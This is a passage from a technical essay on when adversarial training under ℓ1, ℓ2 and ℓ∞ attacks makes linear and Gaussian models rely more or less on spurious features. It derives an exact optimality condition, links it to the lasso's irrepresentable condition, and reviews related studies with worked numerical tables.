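The third assumption is reasonable for a background, which occupies different pixels from the bird. It fails for a colour cast over the whole picture, because the bird's pixels then carry the cast too. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say they study the expected loss because, even for ℓ2 attacks, the behaviour of adversarial training on a finite sample is hard to characterise without further assumptions.

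### Five features, three of them spurious

Their main experiment has two core features and three spurious ones. All five are mixtures of independent standard normal variables Z₁, …, Z₅:

- The core features are proportional to Z₁ + ½Z₂ and ½Z₁ + Z₂.
- The spurious features are proportional to ηZ₁ + ηZ₂ + Z₃, and likewise with Z₄ and Z₅ in place of Z₃.

Each feature is then rescaled to variance 1. The two core features have a correlation of 0.8. The parameter η controls how strongly the spurious features correlate with the core features. At η = 0.25, each spurious feature has a correlation of 0.32 with each core feature, and at η = 0.5 the correlation is 0.55. The true weights are 1 on both core features, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The core features therefore explain 99.7% of the variance of Y, so any other feature can improve the prediction very little.

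Moayeri and colleagues minimised the worst-case loss for a range of budgets and plotted the spurious share. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks the share rose with the budget. Under ℓ∞ attacks it stayed at zero. Solving their formula for η = 0.5 gives these values:

| Attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | Budget at which all weights vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.15% | 4.4% | 60% | 4.54 |
| ℓ2 | 0.36% | 8.3% | 25% | 2.09 |
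| ℓ∞ | 0% | 0% | no weights left | 1.19 |

The shares start tiny because the small noise keeps the error-dependent penalty weak near w₀. Around ε = 1, the penalty becomes strong enough to pull the weights well away from w₀, and the share under the ℓ1 attack then jumps from 4.4% to 60% by ε = 1.24.

A weaker correlation slows the process. For an ℓ2 attack with ε = 1, the share is about 1% at η = 0.25, compared with 8.3% at η = 0.5.

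In an appendix, Moayeri and colleagues also varied the number of features, with either 4 or 10 core ones. Under ℓ2 attacks, the share rose with the number of spurious features. Under ℓ1 attacks with c core features out of m, it levelled off at (m − c)/m, which gives the 60% in the table and would give 80% with 4 core features out of 20.

Finally, they multiplied the spurious features by a scaling factor and repeated the ℓ∞ experiment. With a large enough factor, the model now used the spurious features, and their share grew with both the factor and the budget.

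### Spreading the adversary's budget

Moayeri and colleagues give a game-theoretic explanation. If the model uses only core features, the adversary needs to perturb only those. The spurious features are worse predictors, but the adversary leaves them unperturbed, so the model performs better under attack if it uses them too. Likewise, a model that used only spurious features would do better by adding the unperturbed core features. In equilibrium, the model uses both, and the adversary has to spread its budget over all of them.

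A small example puts numbers on this. Take one core and one spurious feature, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let w₀ = (1, 0). Compare the weights (1, 0) with an equal split, (0.5, 0.5). To shift the prediction by 1, an adversary needs a perturbation of this size:

| Attack norm | Against (1, 0) | Against (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |

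The split raises the mean squared error without an attack by 0.1. In return, an ℓ1 adversary needs twice the budget to change the prediction by the same amount, and an ℓ2 adversary needs 1.41 times the budget. The split doesn't help against an ℓ∞ adversary, who can perturb both features by the full budget at once. Moayeri and colleagues give the same reason for the zero share under ℓ∞ attacks.

They add that a larger scale for the spurious features can break this tie, so they summarise the ℓ∞ case by saying that the model relies on spurious features only when their scale is larger than that of the core features. This intuition is right, but the account does not specify how much larger the scale must be, or whether a strong enough correlation could have the same effect. Wang and colleagues also remark that the conditions behind the trade-off remain unclear.

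### The exact condition

Theorem 1 determines when a robust model takes up features the clean predictor ignores, although Moayeri and colleagues evaluate it only numerically. The condition derived here comes from setting the slope of their worst-case loss to zero.

The loss is σ² + 2c₁σε‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*², where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack. The slope of σ² with respect to w is 2Σ(w − w₀). Write g for the slope of the dual norm at w. Where the dual norm has a kink, it has a whole range of slopes, and g may be any of them. Collecting terms, w is optimal when

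Σ(w₀ − w) = κg, with κ = εσ(c₁σ + ε‖w‖*) / (σ + c₁ε‖w‖*)

The number κ is positive for every positive budget. Because the loss is convex, any w that satisfies the equation is a global minimum.

Now suppose the optimal weights are zero on the spurious features. Let C stand for the core features and S for the spurious ones, so that Σ_CC holds the covariances among core features and Σ_SC those between spurious and core features. The equation splits into two:

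1. For the core features, Σ_CC(w₀ − w)_C = κg_C. This fixes the best core-only weights, and gives (w₀ − w)_C = κΣ_CC⁻¹g_C.
2. For the spurious features, Σ_SC(w₀ − w)_C = κg_S. Substituting the first result, κ cancels and leaves g_S = Σ_SC Σ_CC⁻¹ g_C.

So the robust predictor ignores the spurious features exactly when

r = Σ_SC Σ_CC⁻¹ g_C

is a permitted slope of the dual norm on those features, given that their weights are zero. What counts as permitted depends on the attack:

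- For an ℓ∞ attack, any slope from −1 to 1 is permitted at the kink where a weight is zero, so every entry of r must lie in that range.
- For an ℓ2 attack, the slope on a feature with zero weight is zero, so r must be exactly zero.
- For an ℓ1 attack, only the largest absolute weight counts, so the slope on a feature with zero weight is again zero, and so must r be.

We can read r more concretely by putting a small weight h on a spurious feature and subtracting from the core weights h times the combination of core features that best imitates it. The error without an attack doesn't change to first order, and the change in the core weights lowers the dual norm by rh. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the new weight raises the dual norm by |h|, so the swap helps only if |r| exceeds 1. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, a small new weight doesn't raise the dual norm to first order, so the swap helps whenever r is nonzero.

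In the game-theoretic account, Moayeri and colleagues say that the model benefits from the spurious features if the attack budget is large enough. More precisely, any positive budget is enough under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, although the resulting weights on those features may be very small.

A spurious feature can be correlated with the core features and still have r = 0, but only by coincidence. For example, suppose Y is the difference between two independent core features of equal variance, and a spurious feature follows their sum. The spurious feature is then correlated with each core feature but not with Y, and the robust model ignores it under all three attacks.

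### How large the scale must be

In the five-feature design, both core weights stay positive under an ℓ∞ attack until they vanish, so g_C = (1, 1). Working out r then gives the correlation between a spurious and a core feature divided by 0.9. Multiplying the spurious features by a factor multiplies r by the same factor, so the features come into use once the factor exceeds 1/r:

| η | Correlation with each core feature | r at equal scale | Scale above which ℓ∞ training uses the spurious features |
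|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 2.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 2.12 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

These thresholds refine the summary by Moayeri and colleagues. A larger scale is not always enough to make the model use spurious features, since at η = 0.5 it uses them when their scale is doubled but not when it is increased by half. Nor is a larger scale always necessary. Above η ≈ 2.12 the model uses them at equal scale, and at η = 3 it uses them even at a slightly smaller scale.

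The experiment with broken correlations used η = 0.25 and a scale of 3 for the ℓ∞ attack, just above the threshold of 2.85 beyond which the ℓ∞ model uses the spurious features. At a scale of 2.5, the model would have ignored them.

The budget does not affect these thresholds, since κ cancels out, but it does determine how much the model uses the features once r exceeds 1. At η = 0.5 and a scale of 2, the spurious share is about 34% when ε = 1. The core weights reach zero at ε = 1.06, and the model then uses only spurious features until their weights also reach zero at ε = 1.45.

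In other designs, a core weight may reach zero or change sign as the budget grows, which changes g_C and therefore r.

### The lasso's version of the condition

Statisticians know the ℓ∞ condition from the lasso. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) studied when the lasso picks out the relevant features of a linear model, given enough data. Their answer, the "irrepresentable condition", requires every entry of Σ_SC Σ_CC⁻¹ sign(w_C) to lie strictly between −1 and 1. This is the expression for r, because the slope of the ℓ1 norm is the sign of each weight. The condition gets its name because it limits how far the relevant features can "represent" an irrelevant one.

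With unlimited data, the lasso's optimality condition is Σ(w₀ − w) = (λ/2)g, which is the equation for ℓ∞ adversarial training with λ = 2κ. In this Gaussian model, every robust predictor for an ℓ∞ attack is therefore a lasso solution for some λ. By the same comparison, every robust predictor for an ℓ2 attack is a ridge solution, as long as its weights are not all zero. These equivalences are exact, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues proved an approximate equivalence for features distributed symmetrically around zero.

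Zhao and Yu prove that the condition always holds when there is a single relevant feature, all features have the same variance, and no correlation reaches 1. With one core feature at equal scale, ℓ∞ training therefore never takes up a spurious one. Two core features are enough to change this. In their simplest counterexample, x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and the irrelevant feature is

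x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise, also with variance 1. All three features have the same variance, but r is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3 if the weights on x₁ and x₂ have the same sign.

When run on 1,000 examples with true weights of 2 and 3, the lasso selected x₃ before either relevant feature and never dropped it. With true weights of −2 and 3 instead, r was −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and the lasso set the weight on x₃ to zero for a suitable λ.

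In this case the spurious feature x₃ is attractive because it can replace two core features. If Y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise, the clean predictor has weights 1 and 1, with an ℓ1 norm of 2. A weight of 1.5 on x₃ alone gives almost the same prediction, x₁ + x₂ + ½e, with an ℓ1 norm of 1.5. An ℓ∞ adversary can therefore shift the prediction by only 1.5ε instead of 2ε. The model benefits because one spurious feature summarises several core ones, not because the adversary spreads its budget more thinly or any feature has a larger scale. A photograph's background could play this role if it correlated with the bird's bill, feet and plumage all at once.

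Zhao and Yu give a different explanation for why the lasso selects irrelevant features, and it also fits adversarial training. The penalty shrinks the relevant weights too far, and an irrelevant feature that is correlated enough with the relevant ones then makes up for the lost signal.

How often does the condition hold? Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several combinations, rescaled them so that every feature had variance 1, and gave all relevant features positive weights:

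| Number of features | Relevant features | How often the condition held |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 72.7% |
| 32 | 4 | 83.1% |
| 32 | 16 | 1.3% |
| 256 | 32 | 19.5% |
| 256 | 64 | 0% |

With many features, ℓ∞ training at equal scale will usually take up at least one feature that the clean predictor ignores. A random matrix is a poor model of the correlations in photographs. The percentages also don't measure how much weight the extra features receive, because one violation among hundreds of features counts as a failure. But they do suggest that the zero share in the five-feature experiment isn't typical of ℓ∞ attacks.

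Zhao and Yu also show that, with q relevant features, the condition holds whenever all correlations are smaller than 1/(2q − 1) by a fixed proportion. That allows correlations up to about 0.33 for two relevant features, but only about 0.05 for ten. The condition can also hold at much higher correlations. The five-feature design has a correlation of 0.8 between its core features and still satisfies the condition at η = 0.5.

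On a finite sample, getting weights of exactly zero also requires the right budget. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) finds that ℓ∞ training can recover true zeros when the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. If the budget shrinks faster, the estimated weights are approximately normally distributed, so a weight whose true value is zero comes out small but not zero.

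### What ridge regression adds

Because ℓ2 adversarial training gives ridge solutions in this model, results about ridge regression also apply. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* makes nearly the same assumptions, that Y depends only on the core features and that the spurious features are correlated with them. It measures reliance on the spurious features differently. It replaces an example's core features with unrelated ones, keeps the spurious features, and calculates the covariance between the model's output and the original target, which is zero if the model ignores the spurious features.

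Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, the average score is zero. A ridge penalty generally makes it nonzero, as the condition r = 0 would suggest. The paper also derives an upper bound, which rises as the core features determine the spurious features more closely and as the largest variance of the spurious features in any one direction increases.

That second property extends the idea of scale to groups of features. The pixels of a blue background tend to vary together, so most of their variance lies along a few directions. A small weight along one of these directions has a large effect on the prediction, and both the ridge penalty and the ℓ2 adversary favor small weights.

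An experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks supports this. Before training, the images were altered to spread the variance of their backgrounds more evenly across directions, to varying degrees. The more evenly the variance was spread, the less the regression model relied on the background. Evenness was measured relative to the total variance, so fainter backgrounds alone do not explain the result.

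The same paper shows that a clean share of zero is not the right baseline for some nonlinear models. It analyses random-features models, which pass the input through a very wide layer of fixed random weights and a nonlinear function, and train only the final layer. Such a model behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty even if its training loss contains none, so it can use spurious features without adversarial training.

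### One core and one spurious feature

The two features from the budget example show how the attack norms differ over the whole range of budgets. The variances are again 1, the correlation is 0.8 and w₀ = (1, 0). The noise has standard deviation 0.5. For ε = 0.5, the best core-only weight is then 0.73, with a worst-case loss of 0.787, as in the single-feature example with Theorem 1. These values are the same for all three attacks because the three dual norms are equal when only one weight is nonzero.

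Allowing weight on the spurious feature gives:

| Attack | Weights at ε = 0.5 | Worst-case loss at ε = 0.5 | Share at ε = 0.5 | Share at ε = 1 | Limiting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.73, 0) | 0.787 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ2 | (0.56, 0.25) | 0.705 | 16% | 32% | 39% |
| ℓ1 | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.622 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Here r equals the correlation, 0.8. This is within the permitted range for the ℓ∞ attack, so the classifier still ignores the spurious feature. Under the other two attacks, the classifier would ignore it only if r were zero, so here using the spurious feature considerably reduces the worst-case loss. Under the ℓ1 attack, the two weights become equal at a budget of only 0.38.

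The last column gives the share as the budget approaches the point where all the weights become zero. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate that point for a finite sample. With unlimited Gaussian data, it is the attack norm of Σw₀ divided by the product of c₁ and the standard deviation of Y. The vector Σw₀ lists the covariance of each feature with Y, here (1, 0.8). The resulting values are 1.12 for the ℓ∞ attack, 1.44 for ℓ2 and 2.02 for ℓ1.

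As w shrinks towards zero, the optimality equation approaches Σw₀ = κg. The slope g is then proportional to these covariances, which determines the direction of the last remaining weights:

- Under an ℓ2 attack, g points in the direction of w, so the weights become proportional to the covariances. The share tends to 0.8²/(1 + 0.8²) = 39%.
- Under an ℓ1 attack, g is nonzero only for features that share the largest absolute weight. Both covariances are nonzero, so both weights must be equally large, and the share is 50%.
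- Under an ℓ∞ attack, only the features with the largest absolute covariance keep any weight. The core feature has covariance 1 and the spurious one 0.8, so the share is 0.

The rule for ℓ1 attacks also explains why the share in the larger experiments levelled off at (m − c)/m. Close to the vanishing point, every feature that covaries with Y, however weakly, has the same absolute weight, so the share depends only on how many features of each kind there are. Recording the same background as ten features instead of one would raise the share, even if the ten were nearly identical.

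Under the rule for ℓ∞ attacks, the 0% in the table could easily change. In Zhao and Yu's example with true weights 2 and 3, the relevant features have covariances of 2 and 3 with Y, and the irrelevant feature has a covariance of 3.33. If all features have equal scale, the robust model would therefore use only the irrelevant feature near the vanishing point, and that feature's limiting share would be 100%.

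### Units and the size of the weights

The units of the features affect all these shares, partly because they change what the adversary can do and therefore change the robust predictor. In the two-feature example, multiplying the spurious feature's scale by ten raises the limiting share under the ℓ2 attack from 39% to 98%, while dividing it by ten lowers the share to 0.6%.

Second, converting a trained model to other units changes the share but not the predictions. In the five-feature design with η = 0.5, a scale of 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the share is 34% when calculated from the weights on the enlarged features. In the original units, the spurious weights are twice as large and the share is 68%. Shares are therefore comparable only if they are calculated in the same units, and the natural choice is the units in which the budget is measured.

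The share also doesn't reflect the size of the weights. In the two-feature example with an ℓ2 attack, the spurious weight peaks at 0.25 at a budget of about 0.59, then declines because the growing penalty shrinks both weights. The share keeps rising toward 39%, since the core weight shrinks faster. The covariance measure from *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* avoids both problems. It depends only on the model's output and the target, so converting a trained model to different units does not change it. By that measure, reliance on the spurious feature peaks at 0.2 at the same budget and falls to zero as the weights vanish.

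## When adversarial training lowers reliance on a spurious feature

In the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues, the clean predictor ignores the spurious features, so adversarial training cannot lower its relative reliance on them. Many classification problems don't have that structure. When plumage and background each give separate, noisy evidence of a bird's species, the clean predictor uses both, and adversarial training can raise or lower the relative reliance on the background.

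*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives noisy core features as one reason why accuracy drops when a model loses access to the spurious ones: even the best possible model needs them. It also analyses regression without noise, where removing a spurious feature can still raise the error if data are scarce. Suppose Y = z₁ + z₂, the background is s = z₁ + ½z₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. Without the background, the smallest weights that fit this example predict z₁. With it, they put ½ on z₁ and ½ on s, which predicts z₁ + ¼z₂ and comes closer to the truth. (A background of z₁ − ½z₂ would have made the prediction worse.)

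### A small but precise spurious feature

The core feature from the earlier classification example has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Suppose the classifier also sees a spurious feature with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, such as a faint but very steady tint from the camera that took the waterbird pictures. Both means are two standard deviations from zero, so either feature alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

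The weights below come from the Gaussian formula of Dan and colleagues. The last two columns show accuracy without an attack, first when the spurious feature keeps its training correlation with the label, and then when its mean is randomly +0.5 or −0.5 regardless of the label.

| Attack | ε | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share | Accuracy, correlation intact | Accuracy, correlation broken |
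|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 8 | 80% | 99.8% | 74.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 64% | 99.7% | 85.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 3.42 | 4.75 | 66% | 99.7% | 84.4% |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.56 | 2.46 | 48% | 99.6% | 91.1% |
| ℓ1 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 99.6% | 90.5% |

All three attacks lower the spurious feature's share of the weight. With larger budgets, the share stays at 50% under ℓ1 and falls towards 20% under ℓ2. The clean share of 80% partly reflects the features' units, since each feature contributes 4 to the clean classifier's average margin. Units don't fully explain the decline, because under the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 the spurious feature's contribution falls to 2, while the core feature's falls to 3.

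In the clean predictor, a feature's precision can make up for its small mean, but precision does not protect the feature against an adversary. Robust training therefore favours features with large mean shifts over precise features with small ones. If the tint were the core feature and the other feature were spurious, the same weights would give a spurious share that rises from 20% to 36%, and then to 100% under the ℓ∞ attack.

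### A background that sometimes disagrees with the label

In this example, the spurious feature's mean always has the same sign as the label during training. The model of Wang and colleagues allows exceptions, such as the 5% of waterbirds that appear in a forest in the Waterbirds dataset. In their model, the two labels are equally likely, and the core feature is normally distributed with mean yμ₁. The spurious feature has mean yμ₂ with probability ζ and −yμ₂ otherwise. At ζ = 0.5 the spurious feature is unrelated to the label, and at ζ = 1 its mean is always yμ₂.

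Each feature has a separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ and Σ are its mean and covariance. When a feature is a single number, m is the square of the number of standard deviations between its mean and zero. Both features in the tint example have a separability of 4.

Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, worked out the clean predictor for this model. Its weights are Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ on the core feature and τΣ₂⁻¹μ₂ on the spurious one. The factor τ discounts the background for its unreliability, and it solves

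τ = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − m₁m₂τ/(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Since τ appears on both sides, a computer searches for the value that makes them equal. The discount disappears as the correlation becomes perfect, so τ rises from 0 at ζ = 0.5 towards 1.

Wang and Wang illustrate the effect of separability by training with ζ = 0.999 and testing on balanced backgrounds. Accuracy is 52.8% when the core feature has separability 2 and the spurious feature has 5, 82.7% when both have 5, and 97.0% when the core feature has 5 and the spurious feature has 2. Solving the equation for the same three cases gives about 57%, 83% and 94%, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size.

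### The fixed-point equation under attack

Wang and colleagues then apply their two-stage shortcut, attacking this clean predictor once and fitting a second classifier to the perturbed data. The attack subtracts yεΔ from each example, where Δ is the size-1 perturbation that moves the clean prediction most. The second classifier maximises its accuracy on the perturbed training data:

½ ( 1 + Σ r_a erf( (μ_a − εΔ)·w / √(2wᵀΣw) ) )

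The sum runs over the groups a, such as waterbirds on land. Each group has a proportion r_a and a mean μ_a, already multiplied by the label. ½(1 + erf(t/√2)) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This is the version of Lemma 4 in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text omits the factor ½ in front of the sum, so it would allow accuracies above 100%.

The best weights are Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − εδ₁) and Σ₂⁻¹(cμ₂ − εδ₂), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the core and spurious parts of Δ. The number c plays the role of τ and solves

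c = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − φ(c) )

φ(c) = (m₁ − 2εn₁ − cεn₂ + ε²n₃)(cm₂ − εn₂) / (m₁ + c²m₂ − 2εn₁ − 2cεn₂ + ε²n₃)

with n₁ = μ₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹δ₁, n₂ = μ₂ᵀΣ₂⁻¹δ₂ and n₃ = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. (The published formula for φ has τ in two places where the derivation gives c.) Setting ε to zero recovers the clean equation.

The result is simpler when each feature is a single number with variance 1 and the attack is ℓ∞. If both clean weights are positive, the adversarially trained weights are μ₁ − ε and cμ₂ − ε. As before, the attack subtracts its budget ε from each mean, but the spurious mean is now first multiplied by c to account for exceptions to the spurious correlation.

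Wang and colleagues solved the equation for ε = 0.01, with mean shifts from 0.5 to 3 and all variances equal to 1. For each combination, they mapped how much training on perturbed data changed accuracy on balanced test data. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature. ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was more separable. In simulations, ℓ2 perturbations produced a few scattered gains, which the researchers attribute to noise because they did not appear at neighbouring settings.

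### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ differ

With equal variances, accuracy on balanced data depends only on t, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight, and falls as t rises. Each map therefore shows whether an attack raises or lowers t.

An ℓ2 attack reduces every margin by the same amount for all weight vectors of length 1. Most training examples have a matching background and a large margin. The attack moves them closer to the decision boundary, where a small change in the weights affects more of them. The few mismatched examples already have smaller or negative margins. Protecting the majority therefore becomes more important relative to the minority, and t rises for every ζ between 0.5 and 1.

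An ℓ∞ attack has an additional effect. It reduces the margin by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), and among weight vectors of a given length this sum is smallest when one weight is zero. If the spurious weight is the smaller one, this favours shrinking it further. Differentiating the accuracy under attack with respect to ε shows which effect dominates. A small ℓ∞ budget lowers the spurious feature's relative weight exactly when the clean predictor satisfies

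(1 − t)(1 + t²) > t(1 + t) m₂(1 − τ²)

A moderate correlation keeps t small, so the condition holds. If the clean predictor already gives the spurious feature the larger weight, the left side is negative and reliance rises. Solving for the correlation strength gives these cases:

- With a core shift of 2 and a spurious shift of 1, reliance falls at every ζ.
- With both shifts equal to 1, it falls when ζ is below about 0.89.
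- With a core shift of 1 and a spurious shift of 2, it falls only when ζ is below about 0.71.

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ attack can increase reliance on the spurious feature even when the core feature is slightly more separable. This happens, for example, when the core feature's shift is 2.2, the spurious feature's shift is 2, and ζ = 0.95.

The effects are easier to see with a larger budget, so the next table uses ε = 0.25 for ℓ∞ and 0.25√2 for ℓ2, the same scaling as in the maps. The results are for the weights that maximise accuracy under attack, rather than those from the two-stage shortcut. Each cell shows the spurious share, then accuracy on balanced data without an attack.

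| Core shift | Spurious shift | ζ | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 4.4%, 83.1% | 1.2%, 83.8% | 6.4%, 82.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 10.7%, 96.4% | 8.1%, 96.7% | 12.0%, 96.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 36.5%, 74.8% | 37.8%, 74.4% | 41.1%, 73.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 44.2%, 63.0% | 78.9%, 54.1% | 73.5%, 55.1% |

The gains are much smaller than the largest loss. In the first two rows, the clean predictor relies little on the background, so there is little reliance to reduce. In the last row, the attack weakens the core feature proportionally more than the background, and the classifier ends up depending mostly on the background.

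The first row also fits the rule of thumb for dropping features under ℓ∞ attacks. A background with a shift of 1 and ζ = 0.7 has an average agreement with the label of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and its weight reaches zero at ε = 0.4, even though the background differs clearly from one picture to the next.

### Limits of the two-stage study

Computing the perturbation only once has little effect at ε = 0.01. This method is exact under ℓ∞ as long as the weights stay positive, and under ℓ2 it causes serious errors only at larger ε, as in the earlier two-feature example.

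A budget of 0.01 also has very small effects. It raises accuracy on balanced data by about 0.03 percentage points in the first row of the last table and lowers it by about 0.5 points in the last row.

Setting every variance to 1 hides a more important distinction between separability and mean shift. Wang and colleagues identify separability as a key factor, but in their maps a more separable feature always has a larger mean shift too. In the tint example, both features are equally separable, but the spurious share falls or rises depending on which feature has the larger mean shift. An ℓ2 attack also lowers the spurious share in this example, which cannot happen when the variances are equal.

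The maps are also limited to two dimensions. In them, a feature with a separability of 9 has a shift of 3. With more dimensions, the same separability can come from many small shifts. For example, a background that raises each of 100 pixels by 0.3, with independent noise of variance 1, also has a separability of 9, but an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 erases it.

All the experiments use synthetic data, and Wang and colleagues say that separability is still hard to measure in real data. In the 2024 study, Wang and Wang partly addressed this problem by estimating both separabilities from a classifier's accuracy at ζ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.999, then predicting its accuracy at other values. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracies, including for image networks on a version of Waterbirds with adjustable ζ. Those classifiers had ordinary training, so nobody has yet shown that the estimates predict the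 effect of an attack.

### Agreement with the 2022 result

The two studies agree on more than their main claims suggest. Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found that ℓ2 training increases reliance on spurious features, and Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in most of their settings. For ℓ∞, Moayeri and colleagues emphasise the scale of the spurious features. A larger mean shift plays a similar role in the 2026 maps, because the same budget then removes a smaller fraction of the signal.

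The improvement under ℓ∞ attacks is consistent with the earlier work because the clean share is zero in the regression model but positive in the classification model when ζ exceeds 0.5. The studies concern the same question but use different data, and the 2026 result shows that the trade-off does not always occur.

### The choice of clean predictor

Whether adversarial training lowers reliance on a spurious feature depends on which clean predictor it is compared with. In the tint example, ordinary training on the biased data gives 74.9% accuracy under the broken correlation, and ℓ∞ training with ε = 0.25 on the same data raises this to 85.4%. Ordinary training on data with a balanced tint would give the spurious feature no weight and reach 97.7%.

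Training data can give a good baseline without being exactly balanced. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the clean model to any mix of the four groups. With both separabilities equal to 2, balanced training data give 92.1% accuracy on balanced test data. Among 49³ training mixes spread over the possible settings, the best tenth give about 91.8% or more. No classifier in this model can exceed 92.1% on balanced data, so adversarial training could add at most about 0.3 points to the accuracy of a classifier trained on one of those best mixes.

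Wang and Wang show that when m₂ is at least m₁ + 4√(m₁ + 1) + 4 and ζ is close to 1, several quite different classifiers can be optimal on the training data, some relying mainly on the core feature and others on the spurious one. For m₁ = 2 the threshold is about 12.9, which m₂ might exceed if the spurious feature is a watermark or a distinctive colour. Whether adversarial training raises or lowers reliance on the spurious feature then depends on which of these classifiers one uses as the baseline.

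### Accuracy gaps between classes

A falling spurious share doesn't guarantee that every group benefits. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies Gaussian data in which one class is more common than the other. It compares the classes themselves as its groups, not combinations of class and background.

Robust training can change the direction of the weights, which lowers accuracy on both classes. As in the earlier ℓ2 example with a rare class, it also shifts predictions towards the common class, which lowers accuracy on the rare class and raises it on the common one. The proof covers any attack norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ and any noise covariance that the two classes share.

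One of their examples has four features with mean 1 and 48 with mean 0.5, all with variance 1, and a common class about 7.4 times as frequent as the rare one. The clean classifier misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of examples in either class. Training against an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.75 raises the error on the rare class to 50%, while that on the common class stays below 0.1%.

Adversarial training can widen the accuracy gap between classes on the original distribution even as it reduces reliance on a spurious feature. If waterbirds make up 10% of the data in the tint example, the clean predictor recognises 99.3% of them. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 removes the classifier's reliance on tint, but the robust classifier recognises only 81.6% of waterbirds. It does better on waterbirds with the wrong tint, which misled the clean predictor, raising accuracy from 35% to 81.6%.

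Hu and colleagues found that adversarial training widened the gap between classes in all their imbalanced experiments, which used synthetic data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The widening increased with the imbalance on the synthetic data and digits, but almost vanished on CIFAR-10 when one class was five or ten times as common as the other. They suggest this is because CIFAR-10 images are more scattered than Gaussian data. They also prove that in a model with Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values far more often than Gaussian noise, ℓ∞ robustness can narrow the gap if the class means are far enough apart.

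*DAFA* (2024) proves for another Gaussian model that the difference in error between two classes is larger when the classes are closer together. *GF-Score* (2026) reviews the evidence from neural networks, where robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. Proposed remedies include changing the attack strength for each class and training directly for the worst class.

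### One perturbation for a whole domain

Changing the adversary may also reduce reliance on backgrounds. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply the same perturbation to every image from one domain, such as all pictures taken on grass. Images from a domain often share a background but show different objects, so a shared perturbation should mainly disrupt the background.

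Networks trained on images whose backgrounds matched the class were tested on images with random backgrounds. Adversarial training with shared perturbations gave slightly higher accuracy (72.6%) than ordinary training (71.9%).

The argument is weaker for linear classifiers. With logistic loss and a small budget, a shared perturbation adds a penalty proportional to the difference between a label's average predicted probability in a domain and its actual frequency there. If 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds, this penalty is zero for a classifier that predicts "waterbird" with 95% probability for every picture on water, even though it uses only the background.

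Xin and colleagues also say that the small perturbations of ordinary adversarial training are poorly suited to changes in background. Replacing a lake with a forest makes large changes to thousands of pixels, far beyond the perturbation limits researchers usually set.

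## Small perturbations and changed correlations as two different worst cases

A small perturbation differs from a new background in size and in where it enters the chain of cause and effect. Editing a photograph's pixels changes the measurement after the bird in the picture is already determined. Moving to a country where waterbirds nest in forests, by contrast, changes the process that pairs birds with backgrounds.

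Adversarial training prepares a model for a measurement adversary, such as one that edits pixels. A mechanism adversary changes how a feature is produced, which breaks the feature's correlation with the label. Only the mechanism adversary treats the causes of the target differently from its other correlates.

### A cause and an effect of the same target

Let Y be the level of a river, X₁ the rainfall upstream and X₂ the reading of a gauge in the water. Rain raises the river and the river raises the reading, with independent normal noise of variance 1 at each step:

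X₁ = e₁, Y = X₁ + e₂, X₂ = Y + e₃

Rainfall differs from the river level by e₂, and the gauge reading differs from it by e₃. The clean predictor averages the two, with weights (0.5, 0.5), and has a mean squared error of 0.5. The causal predictor uses only rainfall, the cause, with weights (1, 0), and has a mean squared error of 1.

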